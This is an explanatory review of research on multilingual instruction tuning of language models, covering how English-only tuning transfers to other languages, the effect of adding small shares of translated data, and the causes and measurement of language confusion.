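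In the sports example, the model had clearly learned the facts. It also interpreted the request correctly, since it responded with an explanation of a game, but it failed to produce the right facts in Russian or French. Rhyming is different, because knowing which English words rhyme doesn't help with rhyming in Russian.

English instruction tuning was therefore enough for the model to answer requests in other languages relevantly and in the right form, but less accurately than requests in English. Chirkova and Nikoulina did not grade Llama 2 before tuning, so it is unclear whether the tuning caused this gap or the model was already less accurate in other languages.

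### Newer models and low-resource languages

Chirkova and Nikoulina tested only high-resource languages and models that are now outdated. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (*English is Not All You Need*, 2026) used newer base models, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to solve math problems or to call software tools, and tested them in six languages. Training in almost any single language, including English, improved results in all six, even Telugu, which was never in the training data. But English alone was usually not the best choice, because adding a second language tended to help even in languages absent from both training sets.

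These gains came from base models with no prior post-training. More tuning can hurt a model that has already had a lot of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, tuned the released 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 9,800 English solutions to math problems, and its accuracy on English problems fell from 86.2% to 74.5%. Tuning on six languages lowered it about as much, to 74.1%. So if a model gets worse in Spanish after English-only tuning, the language of the data may not be the reason.

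In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) tuned Poro 34B on 4,692 English conversations. Of the trillion tokens in the model's pretraining, 129 billion were Finnish. They tested the model on 510 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or answering in JSON. It followed 36.4% of the instructions in English and 31.4% in Finnish, but only 47% of its answers to the Finnish prompts were in Finnish. A program that checks for JSON will accept an English answer, so the Finnish score overstates how useful the model was to Finnish speakers. After the researchers added all their translated Finnish conversations, the Finnish score rose only to 34.5%, while the English score rose to 40.0%.

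Basque has only about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Sainz and colleagues further trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct on different combinations of plain Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. Llama itself generated the English instructions, which were then machine-translated into Basque. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the models' answers, and the researchers turned their choices into ratings, which are higher for models that won more often or against stronger opponents.

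| Further training | Average accuracy on Basque tests | Questions about Basque culture | Rating by Basque speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 45.0% | 722 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 62.3% | 65.2% | 1038 |
| Basque text and Basque instructions | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1050 |

The language of the instructions made almost no difference once the model had been trained on enough Basque text, and the two ratings were within each other's margin of error. Leaving out the plain Basque text lowered accuracy by up to 12 points and the rating by more than 300 points. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on Basque text and English instructions, averaged 77.5%, close to the 81.5% of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

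These results suggest that a developer with a limited budget for a low-resource language should first collect ordinary text, which is also far easier to find than instructions. The large gain on questions about Basque culture shows that the model learned facts as well as grammar from the text. But the adapted models still did better in English and Spanish than in Basque on equivalent tests, except on questions about local culture.

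### Whether the accuracy gap has persisted

Newer models still show the gap, and its size depends more on pretraining than on the language of the instructions. The best evidence comes from *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026), which tuned nine base models on a collection of English instruction datasets and, separately, on a version in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. It then tested each model in all five languages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The table shows the six larger models. The gap is the English score minus the average for the other four languages, in percentage points.

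| Base model | English score, English-only tuning | Other languages, English-only tuning | Gap, English-only tuning | Gap, multilingual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 50.2 | 46.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.2 | 67.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.2 | 71.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 58.0 | 42.2 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.4 | 58.2 | 9.2 | 8.0 |

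Multilingual tuning narrowed the gap by at most 3 points. The gap varied much more between base models. OLMo 2, which is mainly an English model, has a gap two to four times as large as that of EuroLLM, which was designed for European languages. Errors in the translated exam may account for some of the gap, but they can't explain the difference between models, because the exam was the same for every model. The effect of the tuning language is less certain, because Baiamonte and colleagues also had other models rewrite many of the answers in the multilingual tuning data.

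In mathematics, the gap has become small for some languages. Li and colleagues gave the released Qwen3-4B 16 attempts at each of 70 competition problems. It solved 92.9% of them at least once in English and an average of 90.6% in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. But it wrote nearly all its reasoning in English when the problem was in Spanish, French or Arabic. The average fell to 84.3% with five more languages included, among them Swahili, Tamil and Urdu.

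Multiple-choice exams and math problems don't measure how often a model makes up facts when it writes freely, the weakness Chirkova and Nikoulina found. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports an open-ended test that asked four recent models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4, for the same facts many times in different languages. The answers varied between languages, much more for people's occupations than for capital cities. The test measured consistency, so it doesn't show which language had the correct answers.

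*SWORD* (2026) does measure accuracy, by testing whether models reject false statements in eight widely spoken languages. Some models with similar baseline accuracy in every language did up to 28 points worse on the false statements in East Asian languages. Both tests used models as their developers had released them, so they show that the problem persists in models newer than Llama 2, but not how much of it comes from tuning on English.

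## Adding a small share of other languages

A developer who tunes a model on English can replace a few examples with translations at almost no cost. Two groups tested this at about the same time, one with Google's PaLM 2 and one with Llama 2, and both found that it clearly improved chat in other languages, including languages still missing from the tuning data. Studies from 2026 confirm that adding other languages helps, but the gain depends on the task and on how weak the base model is in the language.

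### Forty examples out of 4,640

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tuned PaLM 2-S, one of a family of Google models pretrained on hundreds of languages. They combined the 1,000 English examples in LIMA with 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection of crowdsourced conversations, and used Google Translate to translate all 4,640 into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. These languages are all among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data, so the study provides little evidence about languages the model had hardly seen.

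For each language, the researchers tuned a reference model on all 4,640 examples in that language. A larger PaLM 2 model then compared the reference model's answers with those of the model being tested, on 617 translated instructions. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. A model won only if the judge preferred it both times, and a split verdict counted as a tie. The score in a language is the win rate, with each tie counted as half a win. A score of 50% in Finnish therefore means that the model is as good in Finnish as one tuned entirely on Finnish, not that its Finnish answers are as good as its English ones.

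The comparison is only useful if the reference models are good. Native speakers of English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew graded 50 answers in each language, and their grades were similar to or better than those reported for the original LIMA model in English. The judge's agreement with people ranged from 75% in Hebrew to 79.5% in English, compared with 79% to 85% agreement between people.

Shaham and colleagues first tested each of the 12 single-language models in the other 11 languages. The model tuned on English had the best average, and those tuned on Italian and Spanish also did well. English may have had an unfair advantage because only the English examples were free of translation errors. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest average, but it still scored above 30% in nine of the 11 languages.

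In the next experiment, the researchers mixed the languages. Each example appeared in only one language, so every translated example replaced an English one. In the smallest mixture, they divided 1% of the 4,640 examples, or about 46, evenly among the 12 languages, including English. The other 11 languages received 40 examples in total, three or four each, and the remaining 4,600 examples were in English.

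Those 40 examples significantly raised the scores in the other languages. Training ran for up to 2,000 steps of 128 examples, so each of the 40 could be repeated more than 50 times. When the researchers instead divided the data evenly, each language had about 387 examples. The resulting model did about as well as the reference model or better in 8 of the 12 languages, although each reference model was trained on 12 times as much data in its language. English scores fell as the English share shrank.

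The researchers then repeated the experiment with only six languages in the tuning data: English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. The smallest mixture now had about eight examples in each language besides English. Average scores also rose in the six languages that were left out (Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese). The model cannot have learned Hebrew from eight examples each of Arabic and Finnish, so the tuning must have improved its use of abilities it already had.

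The study doesn't identify what the added examples improved. PaLM 2 already answered in the user's language without them. In a manual check of 240 answers from models tuned on a single language and prompted in another, 239 were in the language of the prompt. The judge must therefore have preferred something about the answers other than their language.

### The number and choice of languages

Shaham and colleagues also varied the number of tuning languages from one to six while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The average score in the six languages left out of tuning rose with each language added up to the fourth, reached almost 50%, and then leveled off.

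Part of this rise may come from adding English rather than from having more languages, because English was the best single language to tune on. They added the languages in three orders, one starting with Finnish, one with Swahili and one with Italian. None of the three models tuned on one language had English data, but one of the three tuned on two languages did, as did two of those tuned on three and all of those tuned on four.

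A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers split the 12 languages into random pairs, one of which was English and Spanish. For each pair, they tuned a model on half the data from each language. These models generally did better in the other ten languages than models tuned on either language alone. Adding a second language seems to help, but the evidence that four is the right number is weak.

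The researchers looked for rules about which languages transfer best, and found none. They tuned models separately on each of seven Slavic languages and tested each model in the other six. Croatian and Czech, which use the Latin script, transferred better to Russian than Serbian did, even though Serbian shares the Cyrillic script with Russian. Slovak transferred to Czech less well than the other languages did, although Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other.

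The amount of a language in pretraining didn't predict how useful it was as a tuning language either (correlation 0.22). But with just 11 languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so a strong relationship is still possible. The result also applies only to the language of the tuning data, not the language in which the model has to answer.

### Two to three languages for Llama 2

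Llama 2 was pretrained on far less text in other languages than PaLM 2 was. Kew and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter version and 3,200 English conversations, also from OpenAssistant. They replaced 200 of these with Spanish conversations, then another 200 with Russian ones, and did the same for German, Chinese and French. This raised the non-English share of the data from 6.25% with Spanish alone to 31.25% with all five languages.

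In chat, ratings in high- and medium-resource languages rose sharply when Spanish was added to the tuning data and stopped rising after Russian was added. Languages in the tuning data did no better than languages that were not. Ratings in English barely changed. The researchers concluded that two to three tuning languages, including English, are "necessary and sufficient" for good transfer.

Adding other languages is not always necessary for Llama 2 to answer in the right language, since Chirkova and Nikoulina achieved this with English-only tuning and a well-chosen learning rate. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest rating to answers in the wrong language, so much of the rise in ratings could come from the model switching to the user's language, with little change in the quality of its answers. Their results on other tasks fit this explanation.

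| Task | What the model must produce | Effect of adding other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | An answer in the user's language | Large gain |
| Sentence simplification | A simpler sentence in the same language | Large gain |
| Finding an answer in a passage | A word or phrase from the passage | Small gain in high-resource languages |
| Commonsense questions | The letter of one of five options | No consistent gain |
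| Natural language inference | One of three labels | No gain |

The gains were largest on tasks where the model had to write in the user's language, and there were none on tasks where it only had to pick an option. On natural language inference, tuning in general did not measurably help. The multiple-choice tests are therefore a poor guide to whether adding a little Spanish data makes a better chatbot.

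Adding Spanish and Russian conversations also adds new topics, which might explain the gains. To test this, the researchers replaced the native conversations with translations of the English ones, so that only the language changed. The results were about the same. In another test, they kept the number of non-English examples at 400 and divided them among more and more languages. The ratings rose with each added language, whereas adding more examples in the same languages helped less. It therefore seems better to spread a few hundred translated examples over several languages.

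Ratings in the low-resource languages (Greek, Hindi and Icelandic) stayed low with every mixture, and most of the answers were nonsense. A better base model helped more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed only one language besides English, and its ratings in high- and medium-resource languages often matched those in English. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, did about as well as the larger model and better in Greek and Hindi, but it was still weak in Icelandic. Falcon 7B, whose pretraining text had an even larger share of English than Llama 2's, improved only in major European languages and Chinese.

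### Equal budgets

Both experiments held the number of examples fixed, but neither compared the cost of one multilingual model with that of a separate model for each language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, made this comparison with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions and answers generated by a language model. They machine-translated it into eight languages and tuned models in four ways:

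- a separate model for each language, each on 52,000 examples;
- one model on all the data in all nine languages, which costs as much as nine separate models;
- one model on the English data only;
- one model on a random sample of 52,000 examples from all nine languages, which costs the same as the English-only model.

GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 50 prompts per language, which native speakers had translated. Each answer got 1 to 3 points, or zero if it was in the wrong language, so the maximum was 150 per language. Across 12 of the models, these totals correlated closely with those from human graders, from 0.87 in Chinese to 0.97 in Spanish.

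With the same training budget, the model tuned on the multilingual sample was much more reliable than the English-only one. The English-only models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. Much of the poor performance was again due to language confusion. When the researchers ignored the language of the answers in scoring, the English-only models' scores rose far more than those of the others.

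A single model tuned on the sample also often beat the dedicated models, which were each tuned only on the test language. The researchers tested five base models of about 7 billion parameters in six languages, all tuned with LoRA. The model tuned on the sample scored higher in 18 of the 30 comparisons, even though its training data had only about a ninth as many examples in the test language. The model tuned on all the data beat the dedicated one in 22. Many of the differences were small, and the researchers trained each model only once, so these counts are approximate.

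The value of adding other languages also depends on the training method, and the results were less clear with full fine-tuning. Separate models for each language generally did better than a multilingual one for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and for the smallest versions. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the tuning data, BLOOM tuned only on English did far worse than the multilingual versions with LoRA, but about as well or better with full fine-tuning.

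This experiment shows that a developer who is limited to 52,000 examples and wants to serve speakers of several languages should not make all of the examples English. It doesn't show that a small share of other languages is enough, because the sample had about 5,800 examples per language, so nearly 90% of it was not in English.

### Replacing English data and adding to it

Dhaliwal and colleagues kept all the English data and added data in other languages. Their 220 training runs covered five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models, 22 language mixtures and two tasks. The math task had 10,000 training examples per language, and the API calling task had about 3,000. In API calling, the model writes a command for a software tool, and the command counted as correct only if the tool's name and every argument were exactly right.

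For each additional language, the tuning data included a complete translation of the English data. The two-language models compared with English-only tuning were tuned on English and either Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili. The table shows how often the two-language models had higher accuracy, and the median difference in percentage points.

| Test language | Comparisons won by two-language tuning | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, math |
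|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Another language besides English | 119 of 160 (74.4%) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| English | 30 of 40 (75%) | 0.9 | 3.4 |

These win rates compare models by their overall scores, whereas those in chat studies compare single answers. A model wins if it gets even one more answer right, and the typical gain in math for a language outside the training data was only 1.6 points, or four of the 250 test problems. The comparisons also share just ten English-only models, one for each base model and task. If one of these turned out badly by chance, all the comparisons with it would favor two-language tuning. The reported confidence interval for the 74.4%, from 67% to 81%, assumes independent trials, so it is probably too narrow.

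Even so, the pattern is broad, and the gains in English are surprising. In the PaLM 2 experiments, performance in English got worse as the share of other languages in the data grew. The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things.

Replacing some English examples with examples in other languages tests how to divide a fixed total. If performance in English then drops, the languages may be competing for the model's capacity, or the model may have too few English examples. Adding examples in other languages separates these explanations, because all the English examples remain. In the runs that added data, performance in English mostly improved, so there was little sign of competition. The clearest exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose API calling got slightly worse with more than about five languages.

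But adding data has its own weakness, because the two-language model trains on twice as many examples. The translations contain no new problems, and the English-only models probably didn't stop training too early, since the researchers trained every model for up to six passes and kept the best version. A second English wording of each solution might also have helped, but the researchers didn't test this, so the study can't show how much of the gain comes from the language itself. It also doesn't show that a small share is enough, because half of the data was in the second language.

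Training on more languages could partly make up for leaving out the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, models of all sizes trained on more languages tended to come close to a two-language model that included the test language. For the largest model of each family, mixtures of six or nine other languages matched or beat that two-language model in every case. In low-resource languages, models trained on nine other languages never beat models trained on the test language, and matched them in 62.5% of cases. The nine-language models had 4.5 times as much data as the two-language ones, so this comparison favors the nine-language models.

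With a fixed budget, adding more languages eventually stops helping. *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that results got worse beyond about 14 languages and that tuning on a single language could be competitive. In *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026) divided 200,000 examples among two, three or four languages and found that using more than two did not improve results on a reading test. Average accuracy was between 74.4% and 75.7% with two languages and 73.5% with four. By contrast, *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (2024) reports that when BLOOM was tuned on parallel data in up to 52 languages, transfer generally improved with more languages, though the best number varied by task and test language. The first two studies used multiple-choice tests, which can miss the gains that Llama 2 showed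 in chat.

### Small shares in current models

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, ran a replacement test on much newer and larger base models. They trained decision models, which assign a probability to each of several options instead of writing an answer. Such a model might choose which tool to use or judge whether a request is harmful. The researchers replaced either 2,000 or 8,000 of the 24,000 English training examples with examples in one other language. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was in that language than in English.

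| Language | Qwen3.8 27B, none replaced | 2,000 replaced | 8,000 replaced | Gemma 4 31B, none replaced | 2,000 replaced | 8,000 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Vietnamese | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The researchers treat differences of less than 1.5 points as noise. By that standard, the added data helped Qwen3.8 in Tamil, Swahili and Thai, where it was weakest, but made no clear difference for Gemma 4. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, about 8% of the data. Even with 8,000 Tamil examples, Qwen3.8 had a larger gap than Gemma 4 had with none, so choosing Gemma 4 as the base model would have helped Tamil speakers more than any mixture the researchers tried.

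These results also qualify the finding that performance on structured tasks improves little. Llama 2 may have failed to improve because 200 examples per language were too few, or because it was too weak at the tasks in any language. Qwen3.8 did the tasks well in English but much worse in other languages, so it had a lot of room to improve.

Adding a small share of another language does not replace examples of the task itself. When Du and colleagues added English math problems to Qwen3.8's training data, its accuracy on Tamil math rose from 56% to 84%. Replacing 2,000 of the English examples with Tamil ones from other tasks did not raise it further. Training the model in English to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query cut its accuracy on the same task in Tamil from 94% to 67%, and including the Tamil examples brought it back only to 72%. Accuracy on this task in English changed by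 at most 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

A small share of other languages can also affect which language a model reasons in, which is often English whatever the language of the question. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on about 1.7 million English reasoning examples and at most 5,000 translated ones per language. They compared models tuned on one, two and ten languages besides English. With ten languages, the translated examples equaled about 3% of the English ones. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the models tuned on more languages reasoned in the user's language more often, even when the tuning data had no reasoning examples in that language.

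The final model covered 45 languages and reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on each of six tests. When the question was not in English, a version trained to reason only in English used the question's language at most 28% of the time. Training the model to reason in the user's language lowered accuracy outside English by at most about 3 points on five of the tests, but on advanced math accuracy fell from 18.6% to 11.1%. The training data also included about 4.9 million ordinary examples in 67 languages, so only the multilingual reasoning data was scarce.

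### When a small share is enough

If the base model already writes the user's language well, a few dozen to a few hundred tuning examples are enough to make its chat answers about as good as tuning on more data in that language would. PaLM 2 came close to this standard even in languages absent from the tuning data, and Llama 2 met it in high- and medium-resource languages. Matching the quality of the English answers is harder. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 often did so, but in that test GPT-3.5 both translated the prompts and rated the answers.

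Prompts translated by a language model may make the model being tested look better than it is. Du and colleagues gave 25 decision models the same test questions in human translations and in translations by a language model. Average accuracy was higher on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the gap to English was 15 points with human translations and 6 points with the language model's.

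For math and API calling, the evidence favors translating all the training data into at least one other language, but it doesn't show how much less would be enough. On multiple-choice and classification tasks, a small share is mainly worth trying when the model does much worse in the target language than in English. If the gap is still large after a few thousand examples, as it was for Qwen3.8 in Tamil, switching to a base model that knows the language better is likely to help more than adding instruction data.

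## Why English-tuned models sometimes answer in English

In 2024, several leading open models answered mostly in English when prompted in some other languages, a failure called language confusion. Newer models seldom answer in the wrong language when the whole prompt is in one language, but they often do when it mixes two.

### How an English answer begins

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

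P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the response. Each factor depends on the tokens already written. A response that begins with "Natürlich" is likely to continue in German, and one that begins with "Sure" in English, so the first few tokens largely determine the language of the answer.

In English-only tuning data, every response opens in English, so training makes English openings more likely. The prompts are in English too, so the rules "answer in English" and "answer in the language of the question" fit the data equally well. A Spanish question with a Spanish answer fits only the rule about matching the question's language. This may be why a few hundred such examples helped Llama 2 so much. Kew and colleagues suggest that a little multilingual data teaches the model a simple mapping from input language to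 output language, though they did not test this directly.

A small shift in probability can change the language of a whole answer. Suppose a model responding to a German prompt gives a German first token a probability of 70% and an English one 30%. If it always takes the most probable token, it will answer in German every time. Many chatbots instead sample at random, with a temperature T that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.8, this model would start in English 26% of the time. If tuning moved the original probabilities to 40% for German and 60% for English, a model that always takes the most probable token would answer in English every time.

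In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) located the point where the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 switched to the wrong language and replaced the token there with the one a multilingually tuned version had produced. This single replacement raised the share of responses entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%. The share rose from 28% to 79% in Russian but only from 8% to 37% in Hindi, so replacing one token was often not enough to keep the response in the right language.

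Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined the points where Qwen3-8B's translations switched into the wrong language. A token in the right language was among the three most probable at 99% of these points, but the wrong-language token was the most probable at 57%. Always choosing the most probable token instead of sampling randomly would therefore not have prevented most of these errors.

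### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for this problem. It has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages that the model should answer in the language of the prompt, and 4,500 English prompts with an instruction to answer in another language, such as "Respond in French".

The benchmark distinguishes three errors: a response wholly in the wrong language, a wrong-language line, and a stray word. It scores them with two pass rates:

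- The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which a language identifier finds every line to be in the right language. A response entirely in English fails, and so does one with a single English line.
- The word-level pass rate covers only the responses that pass the line test. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Korean, it is the share with no stray English words. In languages with a Latin script, it is the share with no characters from another script, so an English word in a French sentence goes unnoticed.

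A third score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low. If only 1% of a model's Arabic responses pass the line test and all of those pass the word test, the third score is 2%.

The table shows line-level pass rates in percent, averaged over languages. Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes the Command models.

| Model | Answer in the prompt's language | Answer in another language, named in an English prompt |
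|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. Llama 2 passed 96% of the time in Spanish and 59% in German, but never in Korean. Llama 3 also scored zero in Korean, despite its much larger pretraining corpus.

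Most of these failures were probably whole answers in English. On the same benchmark, Nie and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3 wrote 39.9% of its lines in the right language, and 36.5% of its responses passed. If the failed responses had typically contained just one English line, the share of correct lines would have been much higher.

### The effect of English tuning

Before post-training, the Llama models mostly kept to the language of the prompt. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average line-level pass rate of 98.5% as a base model and 6.0% as a chat model. The rate fell from 94.7% to 12.1% for Llama 3 but rose from 85.9% to 99.6% for Command R. However, a base model may get the language right without answering the question. The Command R base model often translated the prompt instead.

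Marchisio and colleagues then tuned that base model themselves, once on English data alone and once with other languages added. The multilingual instruction data was still 90% English, while the multilingual preference data was half English.

| Version of Command R | Lines, prompt's language | Stray words, prompt's language | Lines, another language named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
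| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

English instruction tuning made the model much better at obeying an explicit request for French but worse at answering a French question in French. Adding other languages to the tuning data nearly eliminated wrong-language lines when the prompt was in the user's language. It helped less when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, where it made no difference after instruction tuning alone and raised the pass rate by about 4 percentage points after preference tuning. Every kind of tuning somewhat increased stray words in the wrong language.

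### Sampling settings and examples in the prompt

Stray English words tend to appear where the model is unsure what comes next. Marchisio and colleagues found nine switches to English in Command R's responses to 15 Chinese prompts. They measured uncertainty as the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the probabilities p of the possible next tokens. Entropy averaged 1.23 at the switches and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine switches are few, but the result suggests that making sampling less random should reduce switching.

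Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made stray words less common in Command R's answers, raising its word-level pass rate from 86.5% to 96.3%. Its line-level pass rate was already 96.8% and rose by less than two points. A lower temperature probably would not have helped Llama 2 in Korean, because its most probable openings there appear to have been in English.

With five worked examples in the prompt, the Command R base model almost always answered in the right language, even though none of the examples was in the language being tested. For the finished chat model, a single example raised the pass rate from 68% to 83% when the prompt asked for an answer in another language, but lowered it from 98.6% to 68.3% when the answer should have been in the prompt's own language. Adding examples is therefore risky for a model that already answers in the user's language.

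### Newer models

Researchers who measured this in 2025 and 2026 mostly found stray words and characters. On a translation test, Zhang and colleagues found unwanted Latin letters in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from the largest Qwen3 model they tested. Newer models have since superseded all three.

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On average, 96.7% of responses passed if English words were allowed, but only 63.3% passed if any English counted as an error. The stricter rule also penalizes abbreviations and technical terms that a Korean writer might leave in English, so the true error rate is between 3.3% and 36.7%.

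Ordinary instruction tuning on data in the target language raised the more lenient pass rate to 99.1%, but it lowered the models' average accuracy on other tests from 58.4% to 50.7%. Choo and colleagues' own method finds the first wrong-language token in a response, takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position, and lowers the probability of those that lead to the wrong language. It achieved about the same pass rate, and accuracy fell only to 58.1%. When the researchers trained the models to avoid English altogether, accuracy fell further, to 56.2%.

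### The skill and the convention

A model tuned on English can answer a German question well but in English. In that case, its skill at following instructions has carried over to German, but it has not learned that people expect a reply in their own language.

*Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) describes a case where the scoring missed this difference. Adding a Hindi distractor to the prompt made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 change script in 148 answers it had otherwise gotten right. Of these, 120 were still correct, but the scoring program required an exact match and counted them all as hallucinations. Correcting for this lowered the measured hallucination rate from 71% to 47%.

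The convention is harder to apply when the user mixes languages. For *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) wrote English questions containing a few Korean nouns, as a bilingual person might, and kept those where human annotators agreed on the expected language. Gemini 3 Pro answered the English questions in English only 22% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 24% of the time. Both usually answered in Korean, which is the opposite of Llama 2's error. Korean questions with English nouns got Korean answers over 99% of the time.

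All five models that Oh and colleagues tested were nearly perfect when the prompt named the language, so they were able to write the expected answer. But they could not reliably infer which language the user wanted when the prompt didn't name one. In 335 real Korean–English conversations, users named a language only 13% of the time. The models seemed to rely on superficial cues, such as the proportion of Korean characters and the language of the last word.

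Post-training contributed to this bias. In the Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 families, versions tuned on instructions and preferences answered in Korean more often than their base models. Training OLMo on a further 1,079 preference pairs raised its pass rate on the English questions from 57% to 66%. This also helped with English questions containing Chinese nouns, which were not in the training data.

### Choosing a language for bilingual users

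The language of a question may not show which language a bilingual user wants the answer in. A person with limited Korean might ask about a Korean custom partly in Korean but need the explanation in English. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the right language, using synthetic conversations that hinted at a user's first language and command of a second. A response passed if it was mainly in the user's first language or, for users with native command of both, in the main language of the question.

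EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen3.5, two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, passed about 64% and 65% of the time. A model that always answered in the question's main language, regardless of the user, would pass about 67% of the time, because that choice is right for every fully bilingual user and half of the others. The scores therefore don't show that either model adapts to the user. When English speakers with limited Korean asked mainly in Korean, EXAONE passed only 2% of the time.

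The larger GPT-5.6 Terra scored 63% when it had to infer the user's background and apply a stated rule, and 78% when the prompt supplied the background. Training on such conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the two smaller models to 85% and 87% with new users.

The pass rule is debatable. Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean–English bilinguals to pick suitable responses for the same kinds of user, and only 71% of their choices satisfied the rule. A model that scores 85% has therefore learned the rule, but users might often prefer responses that break it.

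### Whether English-only tuning is enough for chat

Kew and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 needs at least one language besides English in its tuning data to chat well in other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina concluded that English alone can be enough. Their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kew and colleagues | Chirkova and Nikoulina, main model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Llama 2 | 7 billion, repeated with 70 billion | 13 billion, repeated with 7 billion |
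| English examples | 3,200 | 15,000 |
| Parameters trained | LoRA adapters | All |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵, the best of three |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Choosing each token | Random sampling at temperature 0.8 | Most probable token |
| Wrong-language answers | Lowest grade | Excluded from other scores |

The papers' different scoring rules exaggerate their disagreement. Suppose a model's answers to German questions rate 4 out of 6 for helpfulness, but 40% of them are in English. Kew and colleagues' rule gives each English answer a 1, which lowers the average to 2.8. Under Chirkova and Nikoulina's rule, helpfulness stays at 4 and only the separate language score falls.

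But the rule can't explain the whole difference, because Chirkova and Nikoulina's main model rarely used the wrong language. It scored 1.87 out of 2 for correct language, so at most 6.5% of its answers were entirely in the wrong language. Scoring all of those zero for helpfulness would lower its average helpfulness score only from 1.35 to about 1.26. Model size is also an unlikely explanation, because Kew and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model still needed a second language.

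Data size is a more plausible cause. Chirkova and Nikoulina's model often answered in English when trained on 1,000 examples, but rarely when trained on 15,000. Kew and colleagues used 3,200 examples, which is closer to the smaller set. They trained on 64 sequences per step. If each sequence held one example, the model saw every example 40 times, and this repetition could have strengthened its tendency to answer in English.

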